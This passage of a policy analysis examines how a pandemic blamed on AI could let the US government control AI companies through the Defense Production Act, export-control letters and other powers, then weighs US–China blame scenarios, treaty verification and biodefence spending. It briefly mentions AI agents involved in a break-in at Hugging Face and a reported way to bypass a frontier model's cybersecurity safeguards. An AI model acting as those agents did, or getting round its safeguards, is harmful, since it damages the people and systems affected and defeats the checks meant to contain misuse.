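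Title III lets the government pay for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies, and presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly when using it. In October 2026 Trump announced $150 million to increase petrol and diesel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). The Energy Department had just put $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, one of several projects the administration announced with Republican candidates present, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. A president who can treat a pipeline as national defence would have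 little trouble justifying spending on AI in the same way after a biological attack.

The DPA was still in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers were due to expire on 11 December. Congress had extended them from 30 September in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). By late November lawmakers were discussing another stopgap (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). Congress has renewed the act many times, and even if it lapsed, legislators would probably revive it within days of a severe pandemic.

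A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) to 2031. The bill would limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would restrain a president in ordinary times but not after a pandemic, which would meet at least one of those conditions. The bill would also add public health events to the act's definition of national defence. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

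### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The US government has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against an AI company. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

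Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, argues that the legality of such an order would depend on what it demanded. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the restrictions in the contract, it could say it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government was demanding a new product. The act does not clearly let the government demand products a company does not make, and by default the regulations let companies refuse orders for them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

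An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It might also violate the First Amendment if training decisions count as expression, which courts have not settled. A company facing either order would probably obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and within days ask a court to block the order temporarily.

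When the deadline passed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but it did not issue a DPA order. Anthropic sued. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because officials were calling the same technology both a danger to the military and essential to it. After a pandemic, the government's position would be more consistent, because officials who needed a model for vaccine design could call it essential without also calling it a risk. Few executives would want to explain publicly why they were resisting.

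### The June 2026 letter

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so on 12 June it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig calls the requirement the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

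Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence beyond those the general rules require. Such a letter can apply inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. The 2018 statute does not require a declared emergency, exempts the department from most of the usual duties to consult the public, and limits what courts can review.

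Anthropic could have challenged the letter by citing Commerce Department guidance, issued from 2009 onwards, which told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software on American servers was not in itself an export. People who use Fable 5 send it questions and receive answers, but never receive the model. The dispute ended before a court could decide whether that distinction protects AI companies.

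The government said it was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Asked later about that report, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but he would neither confirm nor deny the report (S&P Global, 2026).

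The department withdrew the letter on 30 June after about two and a half weeks of negotiation, though S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal. Anthropic addressed the bypass with the filter already mentioned. Because the government had acted through a private letter to one company, other developers could not learn from it what standard their own models would have to meet.

Members of Congress objected mainly to the procedure. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters did not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Anthropic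 said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

After a pandemic that people blamed on AI, the Commerce Department could send similar letters to every leading American developer in a day, but the letters could be a poor way to stop a second attack. Export controls apply to foreigners, and Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that could check its users' nationality could keep serving an American attacker. The export rules also exempt most software that is free for anyone to download, so they would not cover an open-weight model that its developer had already published.

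### A voluntary framework backed by threats

Trump's Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, is less coercive. It directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which tests officials would run or what results would lead them to object.

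When Ami Bera, a Democratic representative, asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. After June, a developer that declined the voluntary tests would have to consider that it might receive a letter. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who made a similar point about the DPA. Baker wrote that simply having a power can be enough for the government to get results without using it.

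Threats of this kind work without clear legal authority, so a government can use them quickly. The administration also has an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It can coordinate agencies, but it can compel a company only if a statute gives one of those agencies that power. During a pandemic, a company that wanted to avoid a public fight with the president might comply even without such a statute.

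### What courts would allow

The Supreme Court has rejected broad uses of emergency or public health powers in three recent cases. In August 2021 it ended a national ban on many evictions because the 1944 law on controlling disease did not clearly let health officials regulate relations between landlords and tenants. In January 2022 it blocked a rule requiring employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated or regularly tested, because the law behind the rule concerned workplace safety and most of the justices considered COVID-19 a general risk of daily life. In February 2026 it ruled that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs.

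In each case the government had claimed a very large power from general wording, and the Court wanted clearer permission from Congress. A DPA order to retrain an AI model would be open to the same objection, but a priority order would not, because Congress clearly authorised those. Conditions on federal money are also legally safer. On the day the Court blocked the vaccination rule for large employers, it allowed a similar one for staff at health facilities that took money from Medicare or Medicaid.

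The rulings also took time. The eviction ban lasted almost a year before the Court ended it, and the first of the tariffs lasted slightly more than a year. Courts tend to be most reluctant to overrule the government early in an emergency. In May 2020 the Supreme Court declined to lift California's limits on church attendance, but that November it blocked New York's. In a fast-moving AI industry, a year of state control over a company could decide which company was ahead, even if the controlled company later won its case.

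A 1952 Supreme Court ruling would be an obstacle to seizing an AI company outright. President Harry Truman had taken over most of the country's steel mills that year to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Court ruled that the president had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. The Defense Production Act had been law for nearly two years by then, so its existence does not imply a power to seize companies.

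Even when a statute authorizes a takeover, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Whether it owes compensation can depend on the form of control, as two cases from the Second World War show. After officials took over a coal mine in 1943, the Supreme Court made the government compensate the owners for their losses. But when officials ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work, the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. By that reasoning, a government might halt an AI company's training runs without paying compensation, but it would have to pay if it took over the company, and the leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Restrictions could still be expensive, since a federal appeals court in 2024 allowed landlords to seek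 compensation for the eviction ban.

Buying shares by agreement avoids most of these problems. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in a rare-earth mining company, MP Materials, and the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. By June 2026 a Senate panel wanted an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on the Pentagon's stakes in private companies (Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). If a pandemic damaged the economy so badly that AI companies needed rescuing, the government could gain a large stake in them without compelling anyone.

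### Control in China and Europe

A pandemic would change less in China, where the government already controls AI releases. Companies there need government approval before offering a chatbot to the public, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property. No court could be expected to stop the leadership from taking over an AI company.

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, including ones to requisition property, but the regulations lapse after 30 days and need Parliament's approval within seven. The government chose to rely on other laws for COVID-19. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a permanent power to restrict or recall general-purpose AI models that pose serious risks, even without a declared emergency. But most of the leading AI companies train their models in the United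 States, where neither Britain nor the EU could direct their research.

### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows suddenly in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, a pattern usually called the ratchet effect. If Higgs was right, state control of AI companies that began as a response to a pandemic could continue through the whole AI transition.

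COVID-19 provides a recent test. The table shows seven prominent federal measures.

| Measure | Began | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | January 2020 | May 2023 | Health secretary let it lapse |
| National emergency | March 2020 | April 2023 | Congress ended it |
| Rapid expulsion of migrants on health grounds | March 2020 | May 2023 | Lapsed with the public health emergency |
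| Pause in student loan payments | March 2020 | Autumn 2023 | Congress required payments to resume |
| Ban on many evictions | September 2020 | August 2021 | Supreme Court |
| Vaccination or testing rule for large employers | November 2021 | January 2022 | Supreme Court |
| Legal protection for makers of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments | March 2020 | Extended to the end of 2029 | Has not ended |

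Six of the seven ended within four years, which counts against a strong version of the ratchet, but several lasted well beyond the worst of the pandemic. The Biden administration tried to stop the migrant expulsions in 2022, but Republican-led states sued to keep them, mainly because they wanted stricter border control. Federal spending fits Higgs's description only loosely. It rose from about 21% of national income in 2019 to 31% in 2020, then fell to about 23% by 2024. Much of the remaining difference came from interest payments and an ageing population.

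Hungary is a clearer example from outside the United States. In May 2022, as its COVID-19 state of emergency was about to end, the government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine and kept its power to rule by decree.

The DPA predates COVID-19, but the pandemic made it a much larger programme. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since the 2020 financial year, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone, mainly to expand military production. A president could have asked for that money without a pandemic, so COVID-19 may explain only part of the growth.

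Wartime precedents come closer to state control of an industry. The federal government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920, but Congress gave regulators more power over them at the same time. Control of nuclear technology lasted longer. After the Second World War, Congress transferred the Manhattan Project's work to a civilian commission with a monopoly on nuclear material. Private companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964, and the law still treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created.

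Measures that disrupted ordinary people's lives tended to end because many people wanted them gone. Control of AI companies would inconvenience far fewer people. Its main opponents would be the companies themselves, and some of them might come to like it if it brought public money and kept out competitors. Officials would also have a reason to keep control after the pandemic, since it would become more valuable every year as AI grew more capable. Nuclear technology is therefore probably a better precedent than the eviction ban, although Congress had to pass a statute to make nuclear control permanent.

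### Whether state control would make AI safer

The main safety argument for state control is that it could end the race between American companies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which the fastest team wins and each team chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down but makes its AI less likely to cause a disaster if it wins. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. Merging the American companies would reduce the number of teams, and if the merged project was well ahead of China, it could use some of its lead to make its AI safer. But in the model, greater hostility between teams can also make them take more risks, so replacing competing companies with two rival governments might not reduce the danger.

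Security is another argument for state control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI before the end of the decade, partly because no start-up could protect its models from foreign intelligence agencies. A government can vet staff, guard buildings and share its own intelligence, but its security can also fail. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed designs from the Manhattan Project despite some of the strictest security in the country, and in 2015 officials discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from a federal agency.

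State control would also give a few officials power over a technology that could help them stay in office. A president with exclusive use of the best AI could use it to monitor opponents or replace civil servants who might refuse an illegal order. Private companies have dangerous amounts of power too, but they compete with one another, and regulators and courts can act against them. California could sue OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but it could not easily sue a federal AI programme, and the federal government could classify the evidence.

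Secrecy would make accidents harder to learn from. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in within days because OpenAI disclosed it, and the independent evaluator METR could investigate what the agents had done. The Soviet government, by contrast, hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for thirteen years. Congress would subject an American programme to more scrutiny than the Soviet one faced, but officials who had promised that state control would make AI safe would have a strong motive to conceal a serious failure.

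The government might also want to use AI in ways that make it more dangerous. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Four months later the Commerce Department, under the same administration, restricted the company's models because their safeguards might be too weak. A pandemic would probably strengthen the officials who worry about misuse, but if the country also believed it was under attack, the military would have more influence.

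Lighter forms of control could bring much of the safety benefit without most of these dangers. If officials can see test results and block a dangerous release, they can slow a reckless company without running it. Heavier forms mainly add the power to decide what AI is used for. Giving the state that power would make AI safer only if the people in charge cared more about safety than the companies did. In an emergency, a president could gain that power without having to persuade anyone that this condition was met.

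## Blame for a pandemic and the AI rivalry between the United States and China

A president who had gained control over American AI companies would still have to decide how to deal with China, and after a pandemic that decision would depend heavily on whom Americans blamed. Blame can refer to who actually made or released the pathogen (responsibility), who is publicly said to have done so (accusation), or who people think did so, whatever the facts are (believed guilt). In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government admitted responsibility, said it had used an outdated map, and paid compensation, but many Chinese people never believed that the bombing was a mistake.

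An accusation can harden a rivalry even if it is unproven or false. The accused government usually denies it and often accuses someone else, because silence would look like guilt to its own citizens. It also has a reason to keep inspectors out, because its accusers could use whatever they found. Outsiders then take the secrecy as evidence of guilt. Military planners on both sides prepare for the possibility that the other side acted deliberately, because wrongly assuming innocence could be disastrous.

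### What the COVID-19 accusations did

In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested that the US Army might have brought the COVID-19 virus to Wuhan. Days later President Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". At the end of April, Trump claimed to have seen strong evidence that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory, but did not describe it. Another Chinese spokesperson, Hua Chunying, repeatedly hinted at a link to Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory. *Somewhere I belong?*, a study of Chinese students who returned home during the pandemic, describes such counter-accusations as a way to rally support inside China. They could do this even if no foreigner believed them.

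China's harshest economic response was to Australia, which had only asked for an independent investigation of the pandemic. Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for it in April 2020. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed tariffs of about 80% on barley. It later restricted coal, wine, timber and lobsters, and did not lift the last major restrictions until late 2024. But the two countries were quarrelling before the pandemic. Australia had banned the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network in August 2018, and China had begun its barley investigation that November. In 2020 Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, and the call for an inquiry was only one of them. That call probably does more to explain the timing and severity of the trade measures than the hostility behind them.

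Survey evidence suggests that accusations can increase support for punishment. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020), in *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, randomly assigned 1,071 Americans to read an article saying the virus came from animals, one saying it came from a Chinese laboratory, one presenting both theories, or no article. The articles strongly influenced what people believed about the origin. People who held China responsible were more willing to make it pay for the pandemic and to let governments sue it. Reading about the laboratory theory, with or without the animal theory, also made people less willing to take precautions against infection, so an accusation early in a pandemic could help the disease spread.

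The experiment is weaker evidence about support for punishment than about belief in a laboratory origin, because Bolsen and colleagues randomly assigned the articles but could not assign beliefs. People who already disliked China may have been more ready both to suspect a laboratory and to demand compensation. In a Pew Research Center survey from the summer of 2020, half of Americans wanted to hold China responsible for its role in the outbreak even if economic relations suffered, while 38% preferred to protect relations.

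American opinion of China had been getting worse for years, however. *More than Meets the Eye* (Li 2021) cites a Pew survey from early 2020 in which 66% of Americans viewed China unfavourably, up nearly 20 points in two years. About 13 of those points had come by the spring of 2019, before the pandemic, and the trade war had begun in 2018. When the United States imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, officials justified them by military uses of AI and supercomputers and did not cite COVID-19. The most important American measure against Chinese AI can therefore be explained without the pandemic.

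Scientific cooperation also began to suffer before 2020. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that the investigations of foreign influence NIH began in 2018 had reduced the productivity of American scientists. The share of NIH-funded papers with a co-author from any foreign country peaked at 34.1% in 2018 and fell to 31.9% by 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*.

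During the pandemic, many American and Chinese scientists kept working together. *Tracking and Mining the COVID-19 Research Literature* found that 8% of Chinese papers on the disease had American co-authors before May 2020, and 13% from June onwards. *Consolidation in a crisis*, which compared early COVID-19 research with work from before the pandemic, found that the American share of China's collaborations had fallen because Chinese scientists were publishing much more overall. Cooperation suffered most clearly in research on the origin of the virus, where it might have resolved the dispute over where the virus came from. China withheld data, and in April 2020 NIH cancelled a grant that supported bat-virus work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

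### Four answers to the question of who did it

The table lists the likely effects of blame after a 1918-scale pandemic that kills about 250 million people and leaves both governments functioning. No past event closely resembles this, so the entries are judgements based on current policy and smaller crises.

| Whom people blame | Export controls | Open-weight releases | Military AI spending | Willingness to slow down |
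|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory or model | Much tighter American controls | American bans on Chinese models, Chinese resistance to limits | Large rise in both countries | Falls sharply |
| An American laboratory or model | Less foreign support for American chip controls | American limits likely if the model was open | Rises, especially in China | Rises in the United States, but fear of China limits it |
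| A non-state group with an open-weight model | Little change at first | Best chance of similar limits in both countries | Modest rise | Rises for releases more than for training |
| Nobody in particular | Gradual tightening | No agreement | Rises in both countries | Stays low |

If Americans blamed China, chip controls would be the easiest punishment for a president to use, because the legal powers and the officials to apply them already exist. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened the controls in November 2026, three days before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The United States imposed them while relations were fairly good, so it would probably go much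 further after a pandemic. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

The United States might respond to a leak from a Chinese laboratory by restricting chip exports, because China needs the chips. It might do this even though the leak would show nothing about the safety of Chinese AI. If the pandemic were instead an attack, and the attacker had used a Chinese model, American officials would also demand limits on open-weight releases. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that nearly all Chinese models are open and that China uses them to spread its technology at home and abroad. They expect China to see pressure to restrict the models as an attempt to make it less competitive. An American politician who proposed slowing AI jointly with China would be asking voters to trust the government they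 blamed for their relatives' deaths.

If the evidence pointed to an American laboratory or model, a useful precedent would be the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts and arms control talks. Yet six months later the two governments agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. Both wanted that agreement, and the bombing had killed only three people. After 250 million deaths, no plausible compensation would satisfy other countries. American chip controls might also lose the support of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment.

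Americans would be more willing to restrain their own companies in this case, and restraint by the leading country is especially valuable because that country can slow down without immediately losing its lead. But opponents would ask why the United States should slow down while China caught up. China's government might slow its own developers if it thought their models had the same weakness, or it could decide that the accident showed only that American companies were careless.

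A non-state attacker would give the two governments the most reason to cooperate. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. After the attacks of 11 September, China supported the American campaign against terrorism, and in 2002 the United States put a Uyghur group on a terrorist list, as China wanted. The old disputes remained, but both governments paid less attention to them for a time. A non-state biological attack is also becoming more plausible. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) warns that abilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others.

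The governments could still argue about the model. If it was Chinese, American officials would call its developer reckless, although the Trump administration has also encouraged American companies to release open models for their geostrategic value. China could make the same complaint about an American model. Since both governments promote open models, similar limits on both countries would be easier to defend than a demand on one. The limits would probably apply to releases rather than the pace of development. Kaelber doubts that slowing frontier models would hold back biological threats the way it would cyberattacks, and officials who wanted to keep building could use that argument.

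When nobody can identify the culprit, each side can suspect the other. This need not lead to a crisis. The governments concerned never turned the 1977 influenza into a major public quarrel, but it mostly caused mild illness, and leaders had little to gain from a dispute. *COVID-19 and the Wuhan Diary* found that 93% of the overseas Chinese it surveyed agreed that no country deserved blame for the origin of a pandemic. That view is easier to hold when the pathogen may have come from an animal. If scientists had shown that somebody built it, leaders would face great pressure to name an enemy, and officials would have to plan for a second attack even without proof of who was responsible.

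### How distrust could make AI less safe

Some people expect a pandemic to make the AI race more dangerous through the following chain:

1. A pandemic makes each government trust the other less.
2. Less trust makes coming second in AI seem more costly.
3. A government that fears second place more will accept a greater risk of an AI disaster to avoid it.
4. It therefore spends less time and money on safety, or lets its companies do so.

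A hypothetical calculation shows how the middle steps work. Suppose American officials rate the harm of an AI disaster at 100 and the harm of China getting transformative AI first at 20. A six-month delay for safety work would lower the chance of disaster by three percentage points but raise the chance of coming second by ten. The delay would reduce the expected harm from disaster by 3 and increase the expected harm from coming second by 2, so they choose it. After a pandemic that they blame on China, they raise the harm of coming second to 50. The same delay would now increase the expected harm from coming second by 5 and still reduce the expected harm from disaster by only 3, so they reject it, even though the AI is as dangerous as before.

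The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman rates hostility between teams from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is equally happy whether it or a rival succeeds, so it has no reason to take risks. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The argument could fail in two ways. Officials would have rejected the delay at any figure above 30, so if they already rated second place at 50 before the pandemic, more hostility would not change their decision. American policy is arguably close to that point now. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The pandemic might also make safety seem more valuable. If officials who had just seen one technology kill 250 million people came to believe that the delay would lower the chance of disaster by six points, they would choose it even if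 they rated second place at 50.

The history of biological weapons offers an example of distrust sustaining an arms race after one side had dropped out. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme in history. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that Soviet officials told their scientists the Americans had a secret programme too. However, Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway and used the American threat as an excuse.

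### Whether shared loss could bring the rivals together

Because a pandemic threatens both countries, their leaders might instead come to see dangerous technology as a common threat. The campaign against smallpox is the most encouraging precedent for this kind of cooperation. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

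Smallpox was much easier to cooperate on than AI. Nobody blamed the United States or the Soviet Union for it, a good vaccine already existed, and neither country gave up a military advantage by vaccinating people. Even so, the eradication campaign did not end military competition over smallpox. The Soviet military was producing the virus as a weapon while Soviet vaccine was being used in the campaign.

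The agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 are a closer parallel to AI because they concerned a technology in which the United States and the Soviet Union were competing. Within a year, the two countries had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of a shared disaster had made both leaders more willing to compromise.

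But the crisis ended before it became a war, and the leaders knew who had done what. Leaders who each suspected the other of causing a quarter of a billion deaths would be in a very different position. The treaty banned atmospheric tests, which each country could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests to continue because the two countries could not agree on inspections. An AI training run is harder to observe than an explosion in the atmosphere. The arms race also continued after the agreements, and the Soviet arsenal grew from over 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

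COVID-19 is the most direct test of whether a shared disease brings the United States and China together, and their relations got worse. A pandemic would therefore be most likely to unite them against a common enemy if a non-state group caused it and both governments identified that group quickly. Even then, the nuclear precedent suggests that they would be more likely to agree on communication and a few verifiable limits than on a general AI slowdown.

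### The AI talks and their alert channel

The first official American and Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and MacCarthy and Schonander say the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue.

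Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in May 2026, and in September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how that would work. At the same summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews'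 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In the first weeks of a pandemic, if an American AI company found conversations that matched the pathogen, US officials could use the alert channel to tell their Chinese counterparts before the press reported it. Either government could also use the channel to ask the other to stop its AI companies from deleting records, or to deny in private that it had attacked the other. A Tsinghua University expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and proposes joint or parallel exercises to prepare for AI-related risks. An exercise that began with an unexplained outbreak would test whether officials could use the channel before they knew that AI was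 involved.

The channel may not be ready for a pandemic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn about serious incidents involving its own models, but in the early weeks of a pandemic both governments might not know that one of their models had played a part. One side might also refuse to talk. China refused a call between the two defence chiefs that the Pentagon requested after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

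### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. China and the United States are both members, but the convention has no inspectors or other way to verify compliance. Its members spent years in the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching violators. Verification is hard partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

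In 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The convention's members have also been discussing verification in a working group that covers seven areas. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's progress in August on a proposed body to review scientific developments, and its continuing disputes over controls on transfers of materials and technology. The group then had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference. Its last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with a warning from UN Secretary-General António Guterres that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

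A country that suspected an attack could call a consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention or complain to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States can each veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

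The secretary-general can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons without the Council's approval, under a procedure from the 1980s, but investigators still need permission to enter the country concerned. When Syria requested an investigation of chemical weapons in March 2013, disagreement over its scope kept the inspectors out until August. The procedure also covers only the use of weapons, so a government that claimed a laboratory accident could argue that it did not apply. In the first weeks, the most either government could realistically do to answer suspicion would be to invite foreign scientists into its laboratories. China's leaders did not offer that kind of access in 2020, and American leaders would probably refuse it too if they faced a similar accusation about Fort Detrick.

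## Biodefence spending after a pandemic and its dual-use effects

Even if the United States and China never settled who was to blame for a pandemic, both would probably spend heavily on defences against the next one. Most of that money would make people safer. Some of it could have dual-use spillovers, which are side effects that help a future attacker, make an accident more likely or speed up AI. Scientists might learn how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and their findings might leak or be published. New laboratories might give more people access to dangerous organisms. AI companies might use defence contracts to build more capable general models. A measure can have one of these effects without the others. A new vaccine laboratory, for example, gives more people access to a virus but does almost nothing to advance general AI.

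### The boom after the anthrax letters

The United States had such a boom after the anthrax letters of 2001. In *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, Anthony Fauci recalled biodefence spending of between $50 million and $75 million in 2000 and 2001, compared with $1.7 billion in the president's budget for 2003. *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (Fauci 2002) reports that the same budget proposed a $1.5 billion increase for Fauci's institute, the largest in NIH history.

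Government-wide spending stayed high for at least a decade. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) reports $24.4 billion for civilian biodefence in the financial years 2001 to 2005, then between $5.5 billion and $8.2 billion in each of the next eight years, a total of $72.1 billion. These totals overstate how much was spent solely on defence against attacks. In the 2014 budget request, 88% of the money was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infectious disease or preparing hospitals for disasters.

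Project BioShield, which began in 2004, was meant to create a market for products that only a government would buy, by letting officials promise to buy a drug or vaccine up to ten years before it was ready. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the first decade, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* shows that officials committed only $3.3 billion of it to products, and Congress withdrew the rest or moved it to other work. About three-quarters of the $3.3 billion went to products for anthrax and smallpox, and most of the rest went to protection against botulinum toxin, radiation and nerve agents. The first contract, worth $879 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine, and the government cancelled it in 2006 when the company missed a deadline. Under a later contract, the government bought a smallpox vaccine that doctors also used against mpox in 2022. BioShield left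 the country better prepared for another anthrax attack and for several other known threats, but it would have offered little protection against an unfamiliar engineered virus.

The boom also paid for high-containment laboratories. Level 3 laboratories handle organisms that can spread through the air and cause serious disease, and level 4 laboratories handle the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola. The figures in the table come from *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. They cover institutions registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to hold pathogens and toxins on the select agent list.

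| | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | Up 61% |
| Level 3 laboratories at those institutions | 415 | 1,362 | More than tripled |
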